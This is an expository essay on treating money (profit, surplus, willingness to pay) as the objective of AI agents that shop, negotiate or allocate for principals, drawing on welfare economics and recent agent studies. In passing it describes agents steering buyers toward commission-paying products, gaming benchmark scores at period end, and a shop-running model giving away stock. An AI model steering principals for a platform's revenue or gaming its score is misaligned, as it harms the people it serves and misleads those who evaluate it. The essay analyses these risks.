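# Prices and willingness to pay as reward signals for autonomous economic agents

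## Money as the objective of an agent that acts for someone else

An AI agent is software that takes an instruction in ordinary language, plans the steps and carries them out with little supervision. Some of those steps now involve spending money. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI announced a payment service that lets its agents complete purchases once the user approves, initially available to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Other agents negotiate prices, bid for advertising space or run small shops. The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues use the word for anyone who deploys an agent, including a shopper with an assistant or a retailer with a sales bot.

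Economists have long worried about agents, mostly humans who know what the principal wants but shirk. Software agents pose an earlier problem, because someone has to specify what they should pursue. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare this to writing a contract. Neither a contract nor a reward specification covers every eventuality, so a designer can build a strong optimiser and still not know what it is optimising. According to Shahidi and colleagues, the gap between what people want and what the agent pursues arises because people cannot state their preferences fully or consistently, and because the agent may misread what they do state.

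A sum of money seems to avoid these difficulties because it can be stated in one line. Hadfield and Koh quote an instruction from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, to turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. A monetary objective is any sum of money, such as the price paid, the profit or the final balance, that developers train an agent on, that a principal tells it to optimise, or that an evaluator scores it by. How well it serves the principal depends on what the sum measures, and explaining this requires a few terms from economics.

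### What the sums measure

Welfare means how well a person's life goes for them. Theories differ on whether it consists in satisfied preferences, good experience or something else, but none of them defines it as an amount of money. Willingness to pay, by contrast, is a dollar amount, the most a person would give up to get something. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take to part with something. A reservation price is the limit beyond which a buyer or seller prefers no deal.

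Consumer surplus is a buyer's willingness to pay minus the price. Someone who would pay at most $50 for a pair of headphones and gets them for $35 has a surplus of $15. The $15 measures how much better off the buyer is if we assume quasilinear utility, meaning that an extra dollar is worth the same to the buyer however much money they have left. If the headphones are worth v dollars to a buyer who starts with m dollars, and the price is p, then buying gives a utility of v + m − p and not buying gives m. The difference is v − p, which does not depend on m. The assumption is a fair approximation for small purchases by financially comfortable people, but wealth effects make it inaccurate in other cases.

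Surplus, profit and price are proxies, measurable quantities that someone optimises in place of the actual goal. Goodhart's law, named for the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a proxy tends to stop tracking the goal once it becomes the target. Among the options people ordinarily meet, a high proxy value may go with a good outcome. But an agent that searches hard for the highest value also finds options that score well for some other reason, and it finds more of them the harder it searches.

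*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes training a model to buy produce for a simulated wholesaler, where the goal was profit over 90 days. Early attempts optimised proxies for how well the model restocked single items. Daily proxy scores rose while the 90-day profit fell. This is a clear example of Goodhart's law, but it is evidence against short-sighted proxies for profit and doesn't show whether profit is a good proxy for anything further.

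### Four ways money directs an agent

The most forceful is the training reward. In reinforcement learning a model tries a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer this way. For a deal at price P, the reward was

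R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's private budget and C the seller's private cost. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, a deal at $35 earns 0.75, a deal at the full budget earns nothing and a deal at the seller's cost earns 1. Walking away earns 0, which makes it the best available result when the seller's cost lies above the budget. An offer over the budget ends the episode at −1. On products held out from training, the model's average reward was 0.01 before training and 0.77 after. The best untrained model in the comparison, GPT-5.4, reached 0.40.

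A model can also be instructed to make money in its prompt, the text it receives before it starts work. For about a month in 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The prompt in Anthropic's *Project Vend* told the model that it owned a vending machine and that its task was to "generate profits". Such an instruction does not change the model's parameters, so habits from earlier training remain and can conflict with it. Claude gave away stock, including a tungsten cube, and Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant customers' requests. The company mentioned reinforcement learning on business decisions as a possible later step, which would turn the instruction into a reward.

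A benchmark score influences the developers who use it to choose and tune models, but it can't influence what an agent does during the test unless the agent knows how it will be graded. Evaluators often announce the rule. *Vending-Bench 2*, made by the company Andon Labs, simulates a year of running a vending business that starts with $500. Andon Labs warns the model in the prompt that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. The company clarified the scoring on purpose so that agents would know exactly what to optimise, so the score is also the agent's instruction.

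Two scores can both measure how much money a business made and still reward different behaviour. Vending-Bench 2 gives no credit for unrealised profits. SMB Bench, a wholesale simulator built by Bansal and colleagues, counts sellable stock as an asset and subtracts a reserve for customers whose orders have shrunk after missed deliveries, to stop agents from gaming the score at the end of the quarter. An agent that neglected its customers in the final week could keep the benefit under Vending-Bench 2's rule but would be penalised under SMB Bench's.

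Finally, the revenue of the company that supplies the agent can influence what the agent does, even if nobody writes it into a prompt or a reward. It can affect which products the agent sees, the order in which they appear or the defaults. Shahidi and colleagues warn that an agent supplied by a shopping platform may steer buyers toward the platform's interests. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) notes that shopping sites charge sellers a referral fee as a share of the price, so a more expensive version of the same product is more profitable for the site. Advertising is another growing source of revenue. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers were using ChatGPT's ad platform by October 2026, up from 20,000 in late August. Such incentives are a reason to look for steering, but they aren't evidence that any particular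 agent has steered anyone.

Most experiments so far use money as an instruction, a score or both. Liu and colleagues note that most recent work on negotiation tests language models without further training, and that attempts to improve them typically rely on prompts or outside tools rather than changes to the model's parameters. Most of the evidence therefore concerns general-purpose assistants told to care about money. A model trained on money may behave quite differently, as the jump from 0.01 to 0.77 suggests. If the sum is a poor measure of the principal's good, the trained model will exploit that mismatch more.

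### The case for money

Objectives other than money also have problems. Developers usually train assistants on human ratings of their answers, and raters like agreeable answers. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call such ratings a poor proxy for economic utility. They blame the ratings for sales agents that concede too early and fix on the first high bid without finding out what the other buyers would pay. They instead trained a seller on the profit from the deal. A program or the principal can check that profit with a simple subtraction, without relying on a judge whom the agent could influence by being agreeable.

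Money also allows different goods to be compared on one scale. A shopper who wants a printer cares about speed, the price of ink, noise and the warranty, but an agent that has only a list of these wishes can't determine how much noise to accept for cheaper ink. With a dollar value for each, it could make that trade-off. For some principals, money is also nearly all they want from a transaction. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of a house sale, in which the seller wants a high price and a quick sale, while the buyer may care about the commute, schools, neighbourhood safety, layout, the building's age and much else. Price therefore summarises the seller's aims much better than the buyer's.

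The deepest argument is about knowledge. Hayek argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the economic problem is that the facts needed to use resources well are scattered among many people, often as knowledge of a particular time and place that never enters statistics. In his example, a source of tin fails or someone finds a new use for tin, and the price rises. Users of tin economise, others turn to substitutes, and the adjustment spreads to substitutes for those substitutes, although almost none of the people adjusting know what happened or need to know. Hayek describes the price system as a kind of telecommunications network, in which each producer watches a few pointers as an engineer watches dials.

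A shopping agent that compares prices can respond to a shortage without knowing its cause. If a factory fire makes one printer scarce, the printer's price rises, and the agent will steer buyers who can easily use another model toward that model. An agent that ignored prices would have to learn of the shortage from the news and work out which buyers should switch, and it would do this badly.

On Hayek's account, prices summarize the relative scarcity of things. They don't capture how important people's purposes are, which only the individuals themselves know. An agent therefore has good reason to treat a price as information about cost, but the price alone, whether low or high, doesn't show that the buyer did well. To judge that, the agent needs to know what the thing is worth to its principal, which no market price contains.

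Prices gather knowledge because purchases reflect what people want, so prices could also become less informative if agents do much of the buying and make mistakes. According to Hadfield and Koh, mistaken purchases by AI agents would not distort prices if each consumer has only a small effect on the market and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. A shared bias toward certain marketplaces, or manipulation by a third party, would violate the second condition. A shared bias is quite possible when a few models shop for very many people.

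### Three printers

The result can depend heavily on which sum the agent optimises, as an invented example shows. A buyer asks an agent for a printer and allows it to spend up to $200. Three printers are on sale, and the third column gives what each would be worth to this buyer if the buyer knew everything relevant about it.

| Printer | Price | Worth to the informed buyer | True surplus | Unspent budget | 10% commission | Agent's estimate of worth | Estimated surplus |
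|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $90 | $110 | $20 | $110 | $9.00 | $110 | $20 |
| B | $140 | $210 | $70 | $60 | $14.00 | $210 | $70 |
| C | $195 | $230 | $35 | $5 | $19.50 | $270 | $75 |

B is the right choice. It leaves the buyer $70 better off, against $35 for C and $20 for A.

An agent whose reward is the unspent budget buys A, because that leaves $110, more than the $60 or $5 left by the other options. The buyer ends up $50 worse off than with B. The reward doesn't include what the printer is worth to the buyer, so the agent would have chosen an even cheaper printer over A, even if it were worse.

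Liu and colleagues gave their buyer nearly this reward, and it does little harm there because their agent bargained over one product at a time. When the product is fixed, budget minus price and value minus price differ by a constant, so a better deal on one measure is also better on the other. (The two can still disagree about whether to deal at all. An agent with a $200 limit would refuse printer B at $205, although the buyer would gain $5.) When the agent also picks the product, the gap between the two measures varies from product to product, and budget minus price ignores the difference in quality between A and B.

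An agent that earns a 10% commission buys C, which pays it $19.50, over B and A, which pay $14 and $9. It can't spend more than the $200 budget, but within that limit it favours whatever costs most. In *Querying with Conflicts of Interest*, a shopper for headphones responds to this kind of bias by adding a price cap to her search. A cap of $150 would work here, since it removes C and leaves B as the best-paying option. A cap of $130 would leave only A. To set the cap well, the buyer would need to know roughly what the agent was meant to find out, and the site may still try to guess what the buyer originally wanted.

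The last agent has the right objective, which is to maximise the buyer's surplus, but it has to estimate that surplus. The listing for printer C leads it to estimate the printer's worth at $270, when the true figure is $230. It therefore buys C, with an estimated surplus of $75, over B, with $70. Any overestimate of C by more than $35 would have led to the same choice, provided the agent valued the other printers correctly.

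The commission and the flattering listing lead to the same purchase, so someone who sees only that the agent bought C can't tell which one caused it. A flat fee would correct the agent swayed by the commission, but not the one misled by the listing, which needs better information about printers. The misled agent's own records would also look excellent, because they show a gain of $75, more than the buyer could actually have gained from any printer on sale.

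### Values by assignment

In the example, B is worth $210 by stipulation. Laboratory experiments in economics rely on much the same device. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, set out the theory of induced value, in which the experimenter assigns a value to a good and so knows the right choice in advance. A participant might learn that the experimenter will redeem a token for $210, buy the token from another participant for $140, and keep the $70. Because the token has no other use, participants are motivated by the cash and not by their private tastes. Smith assumed that the decisions of suitably motivated people in such settings bear on theories of the wider economy.

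Experiments with AI agents keep the assigned values, but usually no person receives the cash. In the buyer study by Liu and colleagues, each product came from a dataset with a budget and a cost attached. For a beauty product with a list price of $70 and a budget of $56, the untrained model opened at $50 and soon offered its whole budget, while the trained model opened at $10 and closed at $30. This shows a difference in bargaining skill, which can be measured because the assigned figures determine how much gain was available. Over all the deals it closed in that test, the trained agent captured 84% of the available gain.

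The experiment defines success as budget minus price, but no one was going to use the beauty product, and the definition would hold even if the product were useless or harmful. An experiment that assigns values can test how well an agent optimises, but it cannot test whether the sum of money tracks welfare, because the experimenter has already assumed that it does. The same is true of a simulated vending business whose only stated goal is its bank balance. An agent could score perfectly on such tests however large the gap between the money and the welfare it is supposed to represent. To measure that gap, researchers would have to start with what real people think things are worth to them, then find out how those people fared with what the agent bought.

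## Willingness to pay and welfare: the effect of wealth

What people will pay for something depends on how much they want it and how much money they have. An agent that maximises willingness to pay minus price treats willingness to pay as a measure of the want alone. This does almost no harm when the agent has one principal and makes small purchases. It can do serious harm when a purchase is large, and it can lead to the wrong choice even over small sums when the agent has to choose between principals of different wealth. All of this holds even when people know exactly what a thing will do for them, so it is a separate problem from their mistakes about that.

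### A single principal

Under quasilinear utility, surplus is exactly the right objective, because the principal's wealth drops out of the comparison. It is more realistic to suppose that an extra dollar matters less to people the more they have. Economists often use a logarithm for this, so that doubling someone's money always adds the same amount to their utility. If a good adds a gain of u, a person with m dollars would pay at most the sum b that exactly cancels the gain:

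ln(m) − ln(m − b) = u, which gives b = m(1 − e^(−u))

Surplus is still a sound guide to whether to buy, because by definition the principal gains at any price below b. It is less reliable about which option to buy. Buying at price p raises utility by

ln[1 + (b − p) / (m − b)]

so the agent should rank options by their surplus divided by the money the principal would have left after paying the full b. For the three printers discussed earlier and a buyer with $50,000, that divisor lies between $49,770 and $49,890, and dividing by it changes nothing.

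For a large expense such as rent, the option with the larger surplus can be the worse one for the buyer. Suppose a tenant has $3,000 a month and would pay up to $1,300 for an apartment that costs $1,000, or up to $2,290 for a better one that costs $2,000. The surplus is $300 for the first and $290 for the second, so a surplus-maximising agent rents the first. But paying the maximum would leave the tenant with $1,700 in the first case and only $710 in the second. If utility is logarithmic in the money left over, the gains are 0.16 and 0.34, so the second apartment gives the tenant about twice the benefit. Someone who would give up $2,290 out of $3,000 must want the apartment very badly, because the last few hundred dollars would have to come out of food.

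An agent rarely knows b and has to estimate it from what people buy at different prices. The usual estimate is the area between the demand curve and the price, which ignores that spending more on one thing leaves a person less money for everything else. In 1976 the economist Robert Willig showed that, for a price change that alters surplus by A, the resulting error is roughly ηA/2m as a fraction of A, where m is income and η is the income elasticity (the percentage by which purchases rise when income rises by 1%). With a surplus of $70, an income of $50,000 and an elasticity of 1, the error is about 0.07% of the surplus. *Expected Consumer's Surplus as an Approximate Welfare Measure* notes that the error is generally small if the income elasticity or the price change is small. Weitzman defended the measure on similar grounds, again for a single consumer, in *Consumer's Surplus as an Exact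 Approximation When Prices Are Appropriately Deflated*.

For everyday goods, statistical error in estimating demand usually matters more than the wealth effect. Johnson (1983), in *The Imprecision of Traditional Welfare Measures in Empirical Applications*, analyzed a 5% tax on goods resembling gasoline and fruit. The ordinary and exact measures of surplus differed by about 0.1% or less, which was smaller than the standard error of either. When Johnson estimated the total benefit of a good from demand coefficients only just distinguishable from zero, the 95% interval for surplus ran from below zero to about five times the mean. The wealth effect mattered more for small differences between large sums. In the gasoline example, the two measures of deadweight loss, the part of the consumers' loss that the government doesn't collect as revenue, differed by a third, though estimation error was larger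 still. The same problem can arise when an agent compares two nearly equal options, because it is also subtracting one large sum from another.

Willig's own table includes cases where the approximation fails. With an elasticity of 5 and a surplus equal to 15% of income, one exact measure exceeds the ordinary surplus by 72% and the other falls short of it by 26%. An elasticity of 5 is extreme, but a large budget share can be enough to make the approximation fail. Hanemann (1979), in *Consumer's Surplus Without Apology*, found that formulas of Willig's type can give absurd answers. In one example, where a good takes up three-quarters of the consumer's income, the formula puts the compensation for any price rise above what it would cost to go on buying the same quantity.

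A patient's wealth also caps what they can pay for medical care. Under the logarithmic formula, a patient with $20,000 would pay $19,004 for a treatment with a gain of 3 and $19,865 for one with a gain of 5. If the better treatment costs $900 more, a surplus-maximising agent chooses the worse one, although the extra gain of 2 is worth as much to the patient as a sevenfold increase in wealth. Willingness to accept has no such cap, and the same patient would want about $382,000 to go without the first treatment. The choice of measure therefore matters a great deal for a treatment, but hardly at all for a pair of socks with a gain of 0.001, for which the two measures are $19.99 and $20.01.

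Willingness to pay is unstable for a person in debt because it depends on how much money they have at the time. An agent that learned its spending limits on payday may still be using them the day before the rent is due. If the balance has fallen from $2,000 to $400, the formula cuts willingness to pay for the same gain by four-fifths. A payment that triggers an overdraft fee or a missed loan instalment also costs the principal more than its face value.

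Risk matters for the same reason. When a price is random, expected surplus equals willingness to pay only if demand doesn't depend on income and the consumer is risk neutral, according to *Expected Consumer's Surplus as an Approximate Welfare Measure*. For example, a purchase might be equally likely to make someone who has $3,000 better off by $1,000 or worse off by $900. The expected gain is $50, so an agent rewarded for average surplus would make the purchase. But if the person has logarithmic utility, the purchase is as bad for them as losing about $100 for certain.

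### One appointment, two patients

For small gains, a person's willingness to pay, b, is close to their wealth, m, times the gain, u. Wealth is constant when an agent compares options for the same person, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but it does affect comparisons between people with different wealth.

Suppose a booking agent has one free appointment with a specialist and gives it to whoever would pay the most. One patient has $10,000 and would gain 0.02 in welfare from the appointment, while another has $100,000 and would gain 0.005.

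| Wealth | Gain from the appointment | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.02 | $198 |
| $100,000 | 0.005 | $499 |

The appointment goes to the wealthier patient, who gains a quarter as much as the poorer one. Better estimates wouldn't change this, since both figures are exact. The wealthier patient would get the appointment with any gain above about 0.002, a tenth of what the poorer patient would gain.

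Bar-Gill (2021), in *Willingness to Pay*, uses this kind of comparison to measure how informative willingness to pay is. Willingness to pay is perfectly informative if the person who would pay more always gains more. Bar-Gill measures the shortfall by finding the smallest gain for which a richer person would still pay more than a poorer one, then dividing it by the poorer person's gain. In the appointment example this fraction is about a tenth, so the chosen option can produce as little as about a tenth of the utility of the rejected one.

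Bar-Gill applies this to American wealth data, using the same logarithmic utility function for everyone. A person at the 70th percentile had about $280,000 and one at the 30th about $19,000, a ratio of 14.7. For small benefits, a government that follows willingness to pay may choose a policy that helps the richer person over one that would do about 14 times as much good for the poorer person. For the largest benefits in the calculation, the factor reaches 200, because the poorer person can't pay more than they own. Between the 60th and 40th percentiles, where the wealth ratio is 3.4, the factor ranges from about 3 to 17. A different utility function would give different numbers, and Bar-Gill offers the method without defending any particular function.

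### Who bears the cost

All these figures assume that someone other than the beneficiary pays, as taxpayers do for schools. Bar-Gill finds that the answer changes when the beneficiaries pay, as car buyers do for a compulsory safety feature. The answer also depends on whether the policymaker uses each person's own willingness to pay or a single average for everybody, so the two distinctions together give four scenarios.

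| Who pays | Each person's own willingness to pay | One average figure for everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Others, such as taxpayers | Poor guide, biased toward the rich | Good guide for benefits that everyone values, such as a lower risk of death |
| The people affected | Good guide | Poor guide, which can harm rich and poor alike |

American agencies adjust some values for wealth but not others. The Department of Transportation puts a higher value on an hour saved by air and high-speed rail passengers than on one saved by intercity bus passengers, because the air and rail passengers are richer. Agencies generally use one value for the whole population when they assess a reduced risk of death.

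The appointment example shows why payment matters. Suppose appointments are no longer scarce, but each costs $300 to provide and the patient pays. The wealthier patient buys one and the poorer patient doesn't, which is the right result for both. An appointment would raise the poorer patient's utility by 0.02, but giving up $300 would lower it by 0.03. For the wealthier patient, the gain is 0.005 and the loss is only 0.003. Poorer people's willingness to pay is low because they have other urgent uses for the money, and an agent that spends their money should respect that.

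The fourth scenario, in which an average replaces the individual figure, is a hazard for shopping agents because an agent that knows little about its principal may fall back on what people in general would pay. At Bar-Gill's 70th and 30th percentiles, the average of the two people's willingness to pay for a small benefit is 7.85 times the poorer person's own. An agent using that average would approve purchases that make the poorer principal much worse off. It would also turn down some worthwhile purchases for the richer principal, who would pay nearly twice the average.

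The case for using individual willingness to pay also depends on the price covering a real cost. If the number of appointments is fixed and the clinic auctions them, the price is mostly a transfer to the clinic, so the welfare effect depends on how the money is used.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

The appointment example compares two people's gains, and many economists think such comparisons have no scientific basis. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, likened adding up satisfactions to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor proposed a test that avoids adding them up. Under this test, a change is an improvement if the people who gain could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Kaldor's example was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread but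 hurt landowners. Kaldor considered it "a political question" whether the landowners should actually receive compensation.

Moving the appointment from the poorer patient to the wealthier one passes the test. The poorer patient would give it up for $202 and the wealthier one would pay up to $499, so any payment in between would leave both better off. But the test doesn't require the payment, and without it the poorer patient loses the appointment and gets nothing in return.

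The test can also contradict itself, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose a platform can order either ten apples, which would all go to Eve, or ten loaves, which would all go to Adam. Adam would give two loaves for an apple, and Eve would give two apples for a loaf. If the platform switches from apples to loaves, Eve loses ten apples, but Adam could fully compensate her with five loaves and keep five, when before he had nothing. The switch therefore passes the test. If the platform switches from loaves to apples, Adam loses ten loaves, but Eve could fully compensate him with five apples and keep five. That switch passes too, so the test implies that each order is better than the other.

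Scitovsky's remedy was to accept a change only if it passes the Kaldor-Hicks test and the reverse change fails it. In this example, neither order counts as an improvement on the other. Adding up people's gains in money is even less reliable, as Allan Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law. When a change alters relative prices, the sum can be positive both for the change and for undoing it, even when the Kaldor-Hicks test is consistent. This problem does not arise if there is only one good or if relative prices stay the same.

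*Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* notes that critics in law and philosophy have used such reversals to question cost-benefit analysis in general. This criticism seems overstated for most AI agents. A booking agent that allots a few appointments won't shift relative prices, and the appointment example contains no reversal, because the poorer patient could offer only $198 to get the appointment back and the wealthier one would want $501 to give it up. Reversals are a greater risk for a platform that handles a large share of a city's housing or transport.

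When benefits are large, the outcome can also depend on who starts with the good. Suppose a treatment would bring a gain of 1 to someone with $10,000 and 0.6 to someone with $20,000. If the first person holds it, the second would pay about $9,000 for it, but the first would want about $17,200 to sell. If the second person holds it, the first would pay about $6,300, but the second would want about $16,400. Neither can buy the other out, so the test leaves the treatment with whoever had it first. *Consumer Surplus, the Coase Theorem* (Lozada, 2020) makes the general point that the set of efficient allocations usually changes when the distribution of income does. An agent told to find "the efficient allocation" may therefore find several and be unable to choose between them from the money figures alone.

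### Wealth maximisation and its defenders

The American judge Richard Posner argued that courts and policymakers should maximise society's wealth, measured by what people are willing and able to pay. Dworkin (1980) replied with an example in *Is Wealth a Value?*. Derek is poor and sick, and he owns a book that is one of his few comforts. He would sell it for $2 only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay $3 for it on the off chance of reading it some day. If a tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without payment, society's wealth rises by a dollar. Dworkin denies that this makes society better in any respect, even one that other considerations outweigh.

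Posner (1980), in *The Value of Wealth*, maintained that wealth maximisation is "an ethically attractive guide to social policy", especially for judge-made law. Part of its appeal is that it relies on voluntary exchange wherever people can bargain, so the seller is paid. In his view, courts should imitate the market only where bargaining is too expensive. Posner also argued that people would consent in advance to rules that increase total wealth, since most could expect to share in it.

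These are good reasons to expect wealth and welfare to rise together under sensible institutions, which makes wealth a proxy for welfare, but they don't answer Dworkin's objection that wealth has no value of its own. An automated allocator is also uncomfortably similar to Dworkin's tyrant, because it can move an appointment from one account to another in milliseconds without asking the person who loses it.

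A more practical defence, which the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made in 1994, is that legal rules should aim at efficiency and leave redistribution to the income tax. A rule that favours poorer people discourages earning, as a tax does, because people lose the advantage as they earn more. It also distorts the behaviour it governs, which a tax with the same effect on incomes would not do.

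The appointment example partly supports them. If the wealthier patient takes the appointment and pays the poorer one $300, the poorer patient gains about 0.030, more than the 0.02 from the appointment, and the wealthier patient is still better off. But someone has to make the transfer, and the company running a booking agent doesn't set taxes. Taxes also depend mainly on income, so a poor patient who missed out on a specialist pays the same tax as an equally poor person who never needed one. The reply still seems to give the right measure of fairness for concert tickets, since nobody's life goes badly for want of one and general redistribution can address differences in wealth, but it is much weaker for urgent medical care.

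A platform that collects payments can sometimes pay the compensation itself, which a court or a regulator usually can't. Airlines do this when they pay passengers to give up seats on an overbooked flight. Those passengers have agreed to the price, so nobody needs to compare their satisfaction with anyone else's.

Another common defence, that gains and losses even out over many decisions, is plausible when the same people keep changing sides. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law recounts that the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn saw no point in contract rules that favour sellers over buyers, because the merchants they governed were commonly both. Rich and poor people don't keep changing places in this way. Suppose the two patients compete for 100 appointments, and each time their gains are drawn independently from the same range, starting at zero, with every value equally likely.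 The patient with a tenth of the wealth wins only when their gain is more than ten times the other's, which happens about 5 times in 100. If the appointments went to whoever gained more, each patient would get about 50.

Bar-Gill adds that decisions based on willingness to pay tend to favour the rich, which can make them richer and raise their willingness to pay in the next round.

### Distributional weights

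If the trouble is that a dollar means less to a richer person, an obvious remedy is to count it for less. A distributional weight does this. A common form is

weight = (reference wealth / person's wealth)^ε

where ε is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when wealth rises by 1%. The agent multiplies each person's surplus by their weight before adding or comparing. With ε = 0 every dollar counts the same, and ε = 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility.

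With a reference wealth of $100,000 and ε = 1, the wealthier patient has a weight of 1 and the poorer patient a weight of 10. The weighted figures are $499 and $1,980, a ratio of about one to four, which matches the ratio of their gains. The appointment therefore goes to the poorer patient, as it would for any ε above about 0.4.

Economists have long tried to measure ε. Irving Fisher's method in *Economic essays* was to plot people's want for an extra dollar against their income on log-log paper and read off the slope. According to Fisher, the tax rate should be uniform if the slope is 45 degrees, which corresponds to ε = 1, and progressive if it is steeper.

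Choosing ε involves a value judgement, and so does leaving the weights out, though sceptics of weights often mention only the first. Leaving them out means weighting everyone equally, which Hicks called "just one possible system of weights like the rest". He also pointed out that Marshall and Pigou, who added up money gains, ignored the difference between a rich person's dollar and a poor person's, although their own principles gave them reason to consider it.

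Weights that adjust willingness to pay for wealth work best for small benefits. People can't pay more than they have, so when a poor person would give up nearly everything for a benefit, their willingness to pay understates the gain and the weight has to be larger. To convert the willingness to pay of someone at the 30th percentile of wealth into that of a person whose wealth is midway between the 30th and 70th percentiles, Bar-Gill multiplies by 7.85 for small benefits and by up to 24.64 for large ones. Auction theorists sometimes include this limit in their objective by using liquid welfare, a measure that counts a bidder's value only up to the bidder's budget.

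A platform that used weights would also need to know how wealthy its users are. Many would rather not say, and some would have a reason to lie. For a benefit that nearly everyone values, Bar-Gill's single average figure avoids this problem. For example, a clinic's booking agent could put the same value on a given improvement in health for every patient and rank patients by how much the appointment would help them. It would need medical information, which the clinic already has, but not financial information.

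### Which agents face the problem

An agent that shops for one person with that person's money, as most personal shopping assistants do, doesn't have to compare people. A weight for the buyer's wealth would multiply both their willingness to pay and the price, so it would never change the decision. The agent still has to watch for large purchases.

The comparison can't be avoided when one system serves many principals and can't satisfy them all. Examples include systems that book clinic appointments, assign rides at rush hour, decide whose request runs first when computing power is short, or negotiate for both sides of a sale. If such a system maximises total willingness to pay, it favours its wealthier users even if no one told it to.

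Separate agents can produce the same pattern. If ten thousand people each send an agent to bid for a few hundred concert tickets, the tickets will tend to go to the wealthy even if every agent serves its principal faithfully. This is also true of ticket sales without AI. The seller or platform decides how to ration the tickets, and a better reward for the individual agents wouldn't change their method.

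Training can introduce the comparison less visibly. Suppose a developer scores a shopping agent by the total dollars it saves ten test users, nine who spend $10,000 a year and one who spends $200,000. One version of the agent saves each of the nine 5% and the tenth nothing, or $4,500 in total. Another saves the tenth user 3% and the rest nothing, or $6,000. The developer keeps the second version, though it helps only one user. If the score were the average percentage saved, the developer would keep the first. The reward that Liu and colleagues used for their negotiating buyer happens to avoid this problem, because it divides the saving on each deal by the gap between budget and cost, so a good deal on a $50 product counts as much as one on a $5,000 product.

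## Errors in what people and their agents take a thing to be worth

The booking example assumed that both patients knew exactly what an appointment would do for them. But people are often unsure what a thing is worth to them, and an agent has to work from what they say or have bought. It uses that evidence to estimate what each product on sale is worth to them, then picks the one with the highest estimated surplus. Errors can enter at every step, and picking the highest estimate adds a bias even when each estimate is right on average.

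### The price of a mug

Under the logarithmic formula, a person would want only two cents more to part with a $20 pair of socks than they would pay to get it. Measured gaps are far larger. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave $6 coffee mugs to half of a class of 44 students and let them trade with the other half. Seating decided who got a mug, so about 11 of the 22 mugs should have been traded in each round, but the students made only 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades in the four rounds. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered $2.75 in the first round and $2.25 after that.

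The same students had just traded tokens with assigned values under nearly the same rules. They made 33 trades in three rounds, exactly as many as theory predicted, so they understood how the market worked. The gap appeared only when they had to judge for themselves what an object was worth.

In another experiment, some students owned a mug and could sell it, others could buy one, and a third group chose between receiving a mug and receiving money. The sellers' median valuation was $7.12, against $3.12 among the choosers and $2.87 among the buyers. Sellers and choosers would both go home with either a mug or cash, so differences in wealth can't explain why the sellers' figure was more than twice as high. Buyers valued the mug almost as highly as choosers did, which suggests that people were reluctant to give up a mug they owned but not especially reluctant to spend money. Kahneman and colleagues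 call this the endowment effect.

The endowment effect should matter more to an agent that sells its principal's belongings than to one that shops. A retailer's sales agent should be largely free of it, because people don't become attached to goods they hold for resale. A shopping agent could still encounter it when deciding whether to return a purchase, because someone who would have paid at most $3 for a mug may refuse to give it up for $6 once it has arrived.

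Valuations also depend on when people make them. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy one if they decided in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, than if they decided after lunch. An agent that learns a person's tastes from grocery orders may therefore reach different conclusions if it takes the orders at five o'clock rather than at two.

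People can also give too little weight to costs they will bear later. A common model multiplies the value of everything that happens after today by a factor β below 1. Suppose β is 0.6 and a gadget bought on credit brings $45 worth of pleasure today and $60 of repayments next month. The buyer counts the repayments as $36 and buys. A week earlier, the same person would have declined, because the pleasure and the repayments would both have been in the future and counted as $27 and $36. A purchase history records only the decision at the checkout, so an agent that learns from it will learn to buy such gadgets.

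### Welfare economics with inconsistent choices

If a person's choices conflict, an agent needs a way to decide which to follow. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a criterion that uses only the choices on which the person is consistent. They separate the options from ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that affect the choice but shouldn't affect its evaluation, such as the time of day or an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand. Option x is unambiguously better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

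Someone whose valuations match the medians in the mug experiment values the mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as an owner. In either role, this person prefers the mug to $2 and prefers $8 to the mug. Offered $5, they would take the money as a chooser but keep the mug as an owner, so the criterion doesn't rank the mug against $5. It gives a range of values for the mug, from $3.12 to $7.12, instead of a single value.

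Bernheim and Rangel prove that the strict ranking has no cycles, so a planner who follows it can't make a series of improvements that leads back to the starting point. They also prove that it ranks more options than any other criterion that never overrules a choice. When the inconsistencies are small, the range narrows to an ordinary willingness to pay.

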